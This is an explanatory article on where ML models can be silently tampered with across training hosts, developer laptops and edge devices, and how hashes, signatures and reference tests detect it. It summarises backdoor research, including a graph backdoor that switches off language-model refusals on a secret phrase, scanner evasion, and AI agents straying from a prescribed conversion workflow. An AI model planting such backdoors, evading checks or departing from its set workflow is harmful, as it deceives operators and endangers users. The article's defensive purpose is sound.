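# Trust boundaries between training hosts, developer workstations and edge devices: where a model can be silently altered and what prevents it

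## What is a split training and deployment environment, and where are its trust boundaries?

In a split training and deployment environment, a team trains a machine learning model on one computer, prepares it on another and runs it on a third. The training host is often a rented server with graphics processors (GPUs). On the developer workstation, a laptop or desktop, a person controls the training, converts the model and sends it out. The edge device, such as a camera board, a robot or a factory gateway, runs the model in the field. Files, commands and logins pass among these machines, and different people control each one.

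The edge device receives a model package, which contains the weights (the numbers that training produces), the computation graph (the operations that use them), the preprocessing settings, the list of labels and a configuration. An attacker who can modify any of these files, on any of the machines or in transit between them, can tamper with the model silently, which means changing what the device reports while the model still loads and passes ordinary tests. The first step in defending against this is to identify where a file passes from one party's control to another's.

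### Why the work happens on different machines

Training needs hardware that most teams do not own. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about large language models, which need accelerators, data and engineering capacity that few organisations have. A small camera model needs far less, but a team that trains a few times a year still has good reason to rent a GPU by the hour.

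*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026) gives three reasons from industrial practice for running the model in the field: shorter delay, less dependence on the network link, and keeping sensitive data near the machine that produced it. Roadside cameras that sent every frame to a data centre would each need a fast connection.

A developer workstation sits between the training host and the edge device largely because a trained model must be converted into a form the device can run. Accelerator chips in edge devices usually need a vendor's own format, and the tools that write it often do not run on the device. In *Rockchip RKNN Export*, Ultralytics tells developers who want to run its YOLO object detectors on Rockchip chips to convert the model on an x86-64 Linux PC and copy the resulting directory to the board. Ultralytics prescribes the same route for Hailo's accelerators. Su, Wu and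 colleagues (2026) report in *From PyTorch to the NPU* that developers using Qualcomm chips under ARM Linux typically have to compile on an x64 Linux host too.

Conversely, Ultralytics' software will not load a converted Rockchip model on a PC. A developer can test the original model there, or the intermediate file that the converter takes as input. Rockchip's toolkit also includes a simulator, but a real test of the finished file requires a board.

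Owning or using a machine does not guarantee full control of it. On a rented training host, the team has an account, but the cloud provider owns the machine and administers the layers beneath that account. One developer controls the workstation and probably also uses it for email and other projects. The team owns the edge devices but is not on site with them. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, contrast centrally administered data centres with edge devices scattered in places where people can physically reach them. The devices also stay there a long time. Muthu cites research that found embedded devices more than five years old in systems with high reliability requirements. A device may well still be in use after the laptop that set it up has been replaced and the developer has left the team.

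### The running example

A small team counts vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at road junctions. It trains a camera model on a rented GPU server, converts it to 8-bit form on a laptop, and copies it to 50 roadside camera boards over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login and file copying.

Suppose the boards carry Rockchip's RK3588 chip and the model is YOLO26n, the smallest of its family. Ultralytics lists the file size as 7.4 MB with 16-bit numbers and 4.3 MB with 8-bit numbers. The company benchmarked both on an RK3588 board, using an earlier version of the export. The 8-bit model took 41.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 58.5 for the 16-bit model, and its accuracy score was 0.463 instead of 0.477, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team therefore expects conversion to change the outputs a little and isn't alarmed by a small shift.

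The converter writes a directory with three files: the model; `tail.onnx`, which holds the operations that decode the model's raw outputs so that the software can draw boxes around objects; and `metadata.yaml`, which holds the class names, image size and other settings. To convert a model to 8 bits, the converter also needs calibration images, which it runs through the model to choose how to represent the model's values at that precision. The tool recommends at least 300 images but uses a sample set of 4 if the developer specifies none. These images affect the finished model, but the directory doesn't include them.

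Projects that split training and deployment are common and can be very small. In *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT*, Khatun (2026) converted a network-attack detector, shrinking it from 248.5 KB to 89.1 KB, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Khatun lists an attacker who modifies the model file or the scripts that install it as one of the threats to deployment.

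### The path of the model

The model in the example passes through six steps.

| Step | What moves | Route | Between machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | Software packages, training images, pretrained weights | Outside suppliers to training host | Yes |
| Download | Trained weights | Training host to workstation | Yes |
| Conversion | Weights and calibration images in, model package out | Within the workstation | No |
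| Copy | Model package | Workstation to 50 boards | Yes |
| Load | Model package | Board's storage to its memory | No |
| Return | Field images for retraining | Boards to workstation to training host | Yes |

The table simplifies what happens in practice. Import, for example, happens on all three machines. The first Rockchip export on a PC installs any missing packages it needs, including Rockchip's converter. On the board, the Ultralytics software installs the Rockchip runtime the first time it needs it. Outside code therefore reaches the laptop and the boards without passing through the training host.

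In the return step, pictures from a camera that anyone can stand in front of go back to become training data. Some may also become calibration images, since Ultralytics advises calibrating with images from the real camera where possible.

The weights move from the training host through the laptop to the boards, but the logins start at the laptop. The developer logs in to the training host to fetch the weights and to each board to install them. Whoever controls the laptop can therefore reach both the training host and the boards.

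*Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating machine learning files as they load, has a similar threat model. Its attacker may tamper with a file at any point before it reaches GPU memory, whether in transit to or from a model hub (a shared download site), on the hub itself, or on the user's storage. The design assumes that the machines that sign and verify files are secure, which is a strong assumption for a team that signs files on an everyday laptop.

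### Finding the trust boundaries

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that are under the control of different people, accounts or protections. Data that crosses it needs checking before anyone relies on it. A crossing is any point where a file, command or login passes over a trust boundary. Microsoft (2009) places these boundaries "between where different people are in control", and Microsoft's *threat modeling tool feature overview* lists "machine" as a standard boundary type, along with corporate networks, sandboxes and the divide between user and kernel mode.

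*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) treats the boundary as a change in security assumptions, and the network call or file transfer as only the place where the crossing happens. On this view, a step inside one machine can also cross a trust boundary. Loading a model on a board stays within one zone of trust if only the team's installer can write to the model directory and nobody can get at the storage. If a maintenance contractor is then given an account that can write to that directory, loading the model crosses a boundary.

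Engineers usually look for trust boundaries by drawing a data-flow diagram. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), the original diagrams had four elements (process, data store, external entity and data flow), and a second version added trust boundaries. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues draw a running program as a circle, stored data as a pair of parallel lines, data in motion as an arrow, a person or system outside the design as a rectangle, and a trust boundary as a dotted line.

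In the camera team's diagram, circles represent the training program, the converter and the program that runs the model on each board. Parallel lines represent the stored weights and packages, and rectangles represent the package suppliers, the developer and the street scene. A dotted line surrounds each machine, and every arrow that cuts a dotted line is a crossing.

Hernan and colleagues offer some rules of thumb for checking such a drawing. Data has to come from somewhere, so every store needs a writer and a reader. When the team asks who supplies the calibration images, it finds an arrow that its first sketch probably left out. Similar elements inside one boundary can share a symbol, so one board can stand for all 50. Whatever is on the far side of a boundary should be drawn as an outsider. In the article's example, a server collects accounting files from salespeople's laptops. The first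 diagram shows the company's program running on each laptop, but the improved one removes it because an attacker who has a laptop doesn't have to use that program.

With the diagram drawn, the team goes through it with STRIDE, a list of six threat categories from Microsoft whose initials form the name.

| Category | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | A stranger's computer answers in place of a board |
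| Tampering | Unauthorised modification | Someone edits the package on the laptop |
| Repudiation | Denial of an action one took | A developer installs a model and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | A leak to the wrong people | A thief copies the weights from a board |
| Denial of service | A crash or overload | A flood of connections blocks an update |
| Elevation of privilege | Rights that nobody granted | A program that may only read the model gains the right to replace it |

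Hernan and colleagues check each symbol only for the categories that apply to it: data flows and stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, outsiders for spoofing and repudiation, and running programs for all six. Silently altering a model is tampering by definition, but attackers commonly use spoofing and elevation of privilege to do it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, carried out such an analysis for a pedestrian-detection camera system. They treated the source of raw images and the supplier of pretrained models as separate outside entities. They rated spoofing and tampering as highly likely for the images and the data flow that brings them in, and as moderately likely for the pretrained models. They also rated tampering with stored data as moderate. The ratings came from structured discussion among people in defined roles, so they are informed judgements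 about one design, not attack frequencies.

Engineers disagree about whether to worry about data flows that cross no trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues imagine a security theorist who sees no need to, and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They would spend most of their effort on the flows that cross a boundary and some on the rest, partly because the diagram may be wrong. For example, a database that everyone assumed was local may be on another machine. They also concede that checking each part separately can't prove a system secure, since threats often appear only when systems are joined. This limit applies to a split environment because it joins several systems. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* also warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws, and urges teams to question their assumptions. Two of its examples apply to the camera team: that open-source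 packages contain no malicious code, and that cloud services are inherently trustworthy.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and SSH

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If the developer hashes the package on the laptop and the board computes the same value after the copy, the two files are the same. The hash of the trained weights can't be used for this check, because conversion produces a different file even when nobody has tampered with it.

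A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A signature is a value that the owner computes from a file, in practice from its hash, with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key approved this exact file. The developer might sign the package on the laptop and put the public key on all 50 boards. An attacker who swaps the package can compute a new hash but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

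SSH (Secure Shell) uses key pairs to identify the two ends of a connection. When the developer connects to a board, the board proves that it holds the private half of its host key, the key pair that identifies the machine. The laptop compares the public half with the one it has on record. The developer then proves that they hold a user key, the pair that lets a person or program log in. After that, the two machines exchange encrypted commands and files.

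SSH protects a file only during transfer, whereas a signature can stay with it afterward. Neither guarantees that the model is good. Kim and colleagues note that a signature check confirms that a file is unmodified and was signed with a known key, but not that the signer is trustworthy or the content is safe to use.

### Common variants

Some teams skip the laptop by converting the model on the training host and pushing the package straight to the boards. This removes one copy of the model and one machine from the path, but the training host, a rented server, then needs a login for the whole fleet.

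Larger teams often use a build server, which runs conversion and packaging from a script whenever someone submits a change. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) finds openings for tampering at every stage of such a pipeline, in source code, build scripts, container images and deployment settings. The best-known case is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which a malicious update carried a valid SolarWinds signature. Kim and colleagues note that the signature did not show that the program had been built from the intended source. In their reconstruction, the missing check was one on the build's output before signing. A hosted conversion service, such as the one Ultralytics sells, runs the conversion on another company's machines.

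With an over-the-air update service, the boards fetch new packages from a server, so nobody has to log in to each board. Long-lived fleets almost need such a service, and Muthu lists tested updates and recovery among the conditions for supporting a device over its field life. The service also concentrates risk, and Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely.

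In a newer variant, AI agents do the conversion. Su and colleagues had agents run the tools, repair the computation graph when conversion failed and check the results. The agents strayed from the prescribed workflow whether or not they had detailed instructions for the target chip. Su and colleagues treat this as a reliability problem and call for careful verification. It also matters for security, because such an agent can run commands and write files on the machine where the package is built. The agent should therefore have its own circle on the diagram.

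## How can a model be changed without anyone noticing?

An attacker who crosses a trust boundary can change a model's behaviour by altering any of four things: the weights, the computation graph, the preprocessing and label files, or the runtime, which is the software that loads and runs the model on the device. The runtime isn't part of the model package, but the outputs depend on it just as much.

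### Why a model file is hard to inspect

A change to a neural network is harder to spot than a change to source code. If someone adds a line of code that leaves pedestrians out of a count, a reviewer can find it by comparing the code with the previous version. In a neural network, the same change may consist of small adjustments to thousands of weights, none of which means anything alone. The camera team's 7.4 MB model file has room for about 3.7 million 16-bit weights. Comparing versions doesn't help much, because retraining changes nearly all the weights. When Google (2025) announced a tool for signing models, it called a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" that sometimes comes with arbitrary code.

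The computation graph is easier to read than the weights, because its operations have names and free viewers such as Netron draw it as a diagram. But runtimes and converters merge some operations and rewrite others to suit the chip. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the graph a machine executes depends on the software versions, the optimisation level and the hardware, and that nobody keeps a public register of correct optimised graphs. A developer who finds an unfamiliar operation in a converted model can't easily tell whether the converter or an attacker put it there.

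| Where the change sits | What changes | Access the attacker needs | A check that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Write access to the file, or influence over training | Comparison with a trusted copy made before the change |
| Computation graph | The operations and the connections between them | Write access to the file | Comparison of the graph, or of the whole file's hash, with a trusted copy |
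| Preprocessing and labels | Image size, rotation, scaling, class names | Write access to the settings or the application code | A hash of every file, or a known image run through the whole system |
| Runtime | The software around an intact model | A way to get a package installed on the device | The same images run again on independent software |

### Weights

Attackers usually put a backdoor into a model's weights by training it in. In BadNets, an early technique, the attacker stamps a pattern on some training images and relabels them with a class they choose. The network learns its normal task and also learns to associate the pattern with that class.

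The BadNets attack normally requires many altered training images. Rahaman and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. When 10% of the training images carried the attacker's pattern, the model assigned 68.7% of test images with the pattern to the attacker's class. With a single altered training image, the success rate was 0.3%. The researchers then added a malicious extension to the training software that detected the altered image, fed it back into later rounds of training and strengthened its effect. With the extension, one altered image gave a success rate of 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on the larger ImageNet collection. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 2 percentage points.

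The extension inserted the backdoor into the model's weights during training, so copying the weights to any other machine would copy the backdoor too. The exported file had the same 49 operations and 42.65 MB size as a clean one, so a viewer like Netron would show nothing unusual.

An attacker who can write to a finished file can also edit the weights directly. The number of weights edited doesn't reliably predict the effect. Rahaman and colleagues flipped the signs of 25 of the roughly 25.6 million weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 89.0% to 0.5%, a drop any test would catch. In another experiment, they hid 14 bits of information in language models, spreading each bit over 1,024 weights. This altered more than 14,000 weights, but perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, changed by at most 0.0024.

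Some tampering has no trigger and makes the model a little worse. When Rahaman and colleagues added noise late in training, the finished image classifiers lost between 0.1 and 2.9 points of accuracy. A team would probably blame its settings or bad luck for the loss. Weights can also carry a change that appears only after quantization or compilation, and memory faults on the device can alter them after loading.

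### Computation graph

An attacker who edits a model's graph doesn't need to train the original model or have its training data. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on models already compiled for phones. The attack places a small detector beside the original network, trained separately to recognise an object such as an alert icon. When the detector finds the object, the added operations replace the model's answer with the attacker's. Otherwise, the original answer passes through. The added operations make this choice using ordinary arithmetic, so the graph contains no explicit "if" for a reviewer to find.

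To test the detector, 30 people each took 12 photographs, some of which included a trigger object. When the trigger was the alert icon shown on a phone screen, the detector classified 93.5% of all photographs correctly, with or without the icon, and found the icon in 89.3% of those that contained it. It did worse with a handwritten letter (78.5% correct) and a face mask (81.0%).

Li and colleagues then added the backdoor to five well-known image classifiers. It increased processing time by less than 2 milliseconds per image, and accuracy on 2,000 ordinary images fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points because the trigger detector sometimes gave false positives. The camera team measures accuracy differently, but already accepts a drop of about that size from 8-bit conversion.

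Li and colleagues also tried the attack on 116 Android apps that contained models. In 54 of them, the app still ran normally with the backdoored model. The attack failed on another 34 because they had protections against repackaging, such as a check at startup that the developer's signature is still on the app. It failed on the other 28 because the attack software didn't support their file formats or input types, which an attacker could probably fix. Repackaging checks were the only effective protection they found, and an attacker who can replace the model in storage or during a download may bypass those checks.

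*ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, is a more recent version of the idea. It targets formats that store the graph in the model file, including ONNX, which developers commonly use to move models between tools. The researchers altered a YOLO object detector so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view. Anyone can trigger this by carrying a cup, without editing an image. The researchers report no loss of performance but give no test figures. A test set with enough pictures of people holding cups would expose this backdoor, so a careful attacker would choose a rarer combination.

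In the camera team's package, an attacker could edit the decoding operations in `tail.onnx` without changing the main model file. A check on the main file would still pass.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) extends the technique to two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The added operations switch off the model's refusals when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds on a baseline of 400. Ordinary answers looked the same as before, although this was judged by eye rather than measured on a benchmark.

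A checksum computed over the weights alone would miss this change, because the learned weights stay the same. Schulz and colleagues therefore call traditional model checksums ineffective here, but a hash of the complete file would change, and they recommend hashing or signing the full graph. They also recommend comparing each deployed graph with a stored baseline, which would reveal the added constants and branches.

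It is less clear how long these backdoors last. According to HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic*, they survive fine-tuning (further training) and model conversion. Schulz and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors in their language models survive fine-tuning, and rely instead on earlier work with an image network. If the claim about conversion holds for the camera team's tools, a graph altered on the training host would still have its backdoor when it reached the boards.

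### Preprocessing and label files

An image model gives useful answers only when its input images have the same size, orientation and pixel scale as the images used in training. An attacker who changes how images are prepared can spoil the outputs without changing the model itself.

Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, tried this on Android apps. They collected 517 apps with models in the TensorFlow Lite format, of which 320 used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for tasks such as face detection. Their software looked for the code that prepares images and inserted changes to the height, width or rotation. It succeeded in 261 of the 320 apps (81.56%). The attacker would then offer the altered app in a third-party store with weak checks.

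Sang and colleagues could insert the code into 81.56% of the apps, but they illustrate its effect on results with only two. In those two, face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working completely, which a user would notice immediately. The study shows that this code is easy to reach, but not that an attacker can exploit it without anyone noticing.

An attacker could make a less noticeable change to the camera team's package by swapping "cyclist" and "pedestrian" in `metadata.yaml`. The weights and the graph would still be correct, and the boxes on the screen would be in the right places, but the team's two counts would be exchanged. At a junction with similar numbers of each, this could go unnoticed for months. Reducing the image size in the same file might be even harder to notice, since the model would probably miss mostly distant pedestrians. A hash that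 covers every file in the directory would reveal both changes, as would a test on the board with a picture whose correct labels the team knows.

Few studies have examined tampering with deployed models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 peer-reviewed studies of models that run on phones and other edge devices. Seventeen dealt with attacks, and only two of those dealt with integrity, meaning whether the model still does what its owner intended. Those two, *DeepPayload* and the preprocessing study, both used Android apps. Their success rates may not apply to a camera board, which has no app store and often runs software that one team wrote.

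### Runtime

An attacker can also leave every file in the package untouched and change the runtime, the software that runs the model. Edge devices and servers use many kinds of chip, so runtime makers let other companies write extensions. For speed, these extensions can read and write some of the model's data in memory while the model runs.

Rahaman and colleagues wrote a malicious extension of this kind. It runs a tiny detector on each input and, when it detects a target, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class after the model has finished its calculation. They call the result a "clean model, dirty system". In one example, green cars are classified as birds. Across three image collections and three types of network, the extension caused 98.8% to 100% of the target group to be misclassified, while overall accuracy dropped by 1.0 to 1.6 points.

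A hash or signature check on the model passes because the file is intact, and a valid signature on the extension wouldn't make its code safe. Rahaman and colleagues also ran five malware scanners on the extension, and none identified it as malicious. As they note, the public rule sets behind such scanners contain no entries for this type of attack, so the result is evidence of a gap in the rules but little evidence of how well the scanners find what they were built to find. A monitor that used summaries of each layer's timing and activity scored 0.492, where guessing scores 0.5.

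An attacker has to get the extension installed, for example by publishing it under a name close to a real package's. The camera boards are exposed to that kind of risk because their runtime installs automatically. Rahaman and colleagues worked with ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's runtime, TensorRT. An extension's reach varies a lot between the two. In TensorRT, a plugin receives only the inputs it declares. The team didn't study Rockchip's runtime, so the risk there is unknown.

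### Why accuracy tests miss the change

Suppose tampering affects a model's output on a share *p* of the images it receives, and the team tests the model on *n* images drawn at random from the same source. Each test image is unaffected with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are unaffected is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tampering affects one image in 10,000 and the team tests 5,000, the chance that none of the test images is affected is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%.

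| Share of images affected | Chance that 5,000 tests include none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | about 300,000 |

In the field, one board can process about 2.1 million images a day at 41.2 milliseconds per image. If the same change made one result in 10,000 wrong, each board would produce about 210 wrong results a day, and the fleet would produce more than 10,000.

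The table also overstates the team's chance of noticing the change, because a test can include an affected image without anyone spotting the error. A classifier that is right 90% of the time makes about 500 mistakes on 5,000 random images. That number typically varies by about 21 between test sets by chance, so one extra mistake would not stand out. The tampering would have to spoil roughly 40 images, close to 1% of the set, before the drop in overall accuracy clearly exceeded chance variation.

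Random sampling is an optimistic assumption. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 5,000 frames from one afternoon may provide only a few hundred independent tests. If the team collected all the frames in July, none will show conditions that occur only in snow.

For a deliberate trigger, the attacker picks something that the team has no reason to photograph, so the share of affected images in the test set is zero. The chance of missing the backdoor is then 1 to the power of *n*, which is 1 however many tests the team runs. A bigger test set helps only if it happens to contain the trigger.

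### What detection can find

Besides measuring accuracy, a team can scan the model for backdoors, compare it with a trusted copy, or run fixed reference inputs and check for changes in the output.

Backdoor scanners look for side effects of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Neural Cleanse measures how much it must alter images to make the model assign them to each class. If one class needs a far smaller alteration than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. STRIP alters each input and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become, because predictions caused by a backdoor tend to stay the same.

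Rahaman and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning on models with a backdoor called WaNet, which warps the image very slightly instead of adding a visible pattern. They had strengthened the backdoor with their training extension. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 11.5% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 68.8% of clean ones. Fine-pruning, which tries to remove a backdoor by cutting out little-used parts of the network, left it working on about 98% of triggered images.

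These figures come from researchers demonstrating an attack, and WaNet's designers built it to evade these three defences. Rahaman and colleagues say their extension wouldn't hide a BadNets backdoor from the same tools. Scanning is therefore still worth doing, because it may catch an older or careless attack, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Scanners do little better when the backdoor is in the runtime. Against the runtime attack, STRIP detected between 18% and 27% of triggered images and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. A newer method, BBCaL, scored between 49.6% and 53.8% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Defences can also be impractical on edge devices. Li and colleagues observed in 2021 that the defences of the time were a poor fit for compiled models because they needed either some training or a large set of test samples.

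Scanners for training data can also fail when only a small share of the data has been altered. Rahaman and colleagues ran two scanners, SPECTRE and TED, on CIFAR-10 with BadNets images mixed in. Both detected at least 96% of the altered images when these made up 2.5% or more of the data, but neither detected any when they made up 0.5%.

Comparing a model with a trusted copy, either bit by bit or by hash, is far more reliable than scanning it. The comparison finds any change to the stored package, even if the defender doesn't know what the attacker did. It has to cover the whole package, because comparing only the weights misses the graph backdoor described in *ShadowLogic*, and comparing only the graph misses a backdoor trained into the weights.

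Comparing a model with the team's master copy is useful only if the master copy can be trusted. If an attacker added a backdoor during training, the master copy contains it too, and every later comparison will find no difference. To check a converted file, the team could convert the trusted weights again on a clean machine and compare the two files, provided that the converter produces the same file each time.

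Comparing a model's behaviour before and after conversion is harder, because legitimate tools change behaviour too. Schulz and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 ONNX models in which nearly 30% of the classification networks differed in accuracy after ordinary optimisation. A team that investigated every difference would spend most of its time on harmless ones.

The team can keep a fixed set of reference images and a trusted board's exact outputs for them. It periodically runs the same images on each deployed board and compares the scores, not just the final labels. Because the images go through the whole system, this catches swapped class names, wrong rotation and a replaced model, including problems that a hash of the model file would miss.

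Comparing answers image by image on a reference set can also catch a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the set, if the backdoor sometimes changes answers without the trigger. The *DeepPayload* version of MobileNetV2, a common phone model, lost 1.1 points of accuracy on 2,000 images, so at least 22 answers changed. That drop in accuracy is easy to dismiss, but an image-by-image comparison would show each of the 22 as a sudden switch to a different answer. With 500 reference images and a change in 1.1% of answers, the chance of at least one such switch is 1 − 0.989⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.6%.

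A precise trigger defeats a check that runs the model on reference images. Wickens and colleagues note that a trigger can depend on a checksum of the input, so almost no image but the attacker's own would set it off. A malicious runtime could also, in principle, recognise a fixed reference set and produce the correct outputs for those images. Changing some of the images regularly would make that harder.

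To detect tampering in the runtime, Rahaman and colleagues suggest rerunning a sample of the device's real work on independent software. They haven't built such a system, and they warn that it would have to tolerate harmless numerical differences without hiding an attack. The advantage is that it tests images from the field, where the trigger appears. The camera boards already send some pictures back for retraining, so the team could run a trusted copy of the model on those and compare the answers. If it checked one image in 1,000, chosen at random, it would catch a change that gave wrong answers on 10,000 images a day across the fleet about ten times a day. If an attacker used the trigger on a single image, the chance of catching it would be one in 1,000.

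## What can alter a model on the training host?

Anyone who can write to the training host's files or run code there can alter the model before a trustworthy copy exists. The team's master copy will then contain the change.

### What the host takes in and who can write to it

*Becoming the Trainer* (Hawkins, 2025) describes training environments from the viewpoint of an IBM team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. Such an environment usually has notebooks (documents in which people write and run code), rented computers for training, storage for the resulting files, and a registry of model versions. The registry entry points to a training job, and the weights are in the separate storage, so an account that can write to the storage may be able to replace a model without changing its registry entry. Hawkins demonstrated attacks with modified model files on Amazon's SageMaker and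 Microsoft's Azure ML.

Two of the other demonstrations required no direct login to the training machine. In one, Hawkins changed a project file in a source code repository, and an automated process pulled the change into the training environment. In the other, a malicious startup script ran when a notebook server restarted.

The camera team has one rented server and probably no registry, but it has most of the same kinds of writer.

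| Who or what can write | What it can alter | How this could happen to the camera team |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague or former colleague | Code, images and weights in shared folders | A contractor's login still works after the contract ends |
| A scheduled job | Anything its account can write to | A nightly script fetches the newest training code without review |
| A notebook server | Anything the person running it can write to | The server accepts connections from the internet without a password |
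| Shared storage | Checkpoints (weights saved during or after training) | Another project has write access to the same disk |
| A downloaded package | The training software | An update adds code that changes the training images |
| Pretrained weights | The model's starting point, and more if the file runs code | A developer downloads a copy from an unfamiliar account |
| Images from the boards | What the next model learns | One board sends altered pictures |
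| The provider or another customer | Potentially everything on the server | Someone breaks through the separation between customers |

If the team runs everything under one account, these distinctions mostly disappear, and a package that a developer installed to draw graphs can overwrite the finished weights.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alleges that a doctoral intern sabotaged an internal training project by tampering with its code in June and July 2024, out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing court accepted the suit. The press accounts rely largely on ByteDance's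 allegations and do not report a ruling.

They also differ on what the intern affected. Futurism quotes a ByteDance statement that the intern interfered with a research project of the company's commercial technology team but did not affect commercial projects or the company's large models. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* describes disruption to the training of large language models, though it adds that ByteDance dismissed rumours of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs. ByteDance knows the facts best but has a reason to play down the damage. None of these accounts describes a tampered model reaching users, so the case is evidence of sabotaged training, not of a hidden backdoor in a product.

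*Sentry* cites the case as a reason to verify models and datasets regularly, ideally before every use, and attributes such attacks to missing authenticity checks. Those checks would detect a file swapped after training, but they would do less against the conduct ByteDance alleges. If an insider changes the training code, the run produces bad weights, and the team's normal process then signs them as genuine. Requiring a second person to approve code changes, and recording which version ran, would address that more directly.

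### Stolen computing power and data on Ray clusters

Outsiders have broken into training hosts on a much larger scale, but mostly for other purposes. Many of the known attacks involve Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python and machine learning work across many computers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) explain in *ShadowRay 2.0* that attackers could submit jobs to exposed Ray systems without logging in. Ray's maintainers disputed that this was a flaw, because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks, and they had not patched it as of November 2025.

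Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first report in March 2024. They confirmed only "a portion" of these as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency. They held processor use to about 60% and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. They also stole database passwords, and on some machines they could read private models. One server had access to a shared disk containing a 240 GB compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report no altered model, but they don't describe comparing any model with an earlier copy, so they could easily have missed one.

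On at least one machine, the attackers added their own SSH key to the list of keys that may log in as root, the account with full control. This would have let them rewrite any checkpoint on the machine's own disk. The key could also keep working after the team closed the original opening, so a team that finds a cryptocurrency miner on its training host should also stop trusting the models there.

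Later campaigns had similar aims. *Threat Alert* (Morag, 2026) describes a group called TeamPCP that began attacking exposed Ray dashboards and other cloud services in December 2025. The group wanted to steal data, extort victims, mine cryptocurrency and build a network for further attacks.

In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a separate flaw in Ray. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA gave federal agencies until 20 August to update the software or stop using it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that a developer could trigger the attack by visiting a malicious website in Firefox or Safari while running Ray. The browser would then pass the attacker's commands to a Ray service that wasn't open to the internet, so a firewall that blocks only incoming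 connections would not have stopped the attack. Version 2.52.0 fixes the flaw.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a more recent scan of AI services in general, in which researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login. This number isn't comparable to the Ray count because the two scans looked for different things.

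### How loading a file can run a program

An attacker can run code on a training host without breaking into it if the team downloads and loads a pretrained model that contains the code. This works because two common ways of sharing models allow a file to run commands.

Loading a downloaded model can run code on the training host in two ways. The first is through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs. PyTorch, the framework behind YOLO, has traditionally used pickle in its `.pt` files. The second is through custom code. Some models have components that the standard libraries lack, so their creators publish Python files alongside the weights. If the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, the library downloads these files and runs them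 with the user's full permissions.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with custom code that runs when a model is loaded, across five model hosting sites. Hugging Face, the largest site, had 36,697 of them, or 1.74% of its 2.1 million models. The total is approximate because the researchers identified many repositories by their file names, and some probably appear twice because one of the smaller sites copies models in bulk from elsewhere.

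Very little of this code is known to be malicious. A malware pattern scanner flagged 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 82.5% of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Four other scanners found nothing in the code that runs at loading, but they mainly inspect saved model files and weren't designed for this kind of code. The 45,000 repositories therefore show how often users have to trust a stranger's code.

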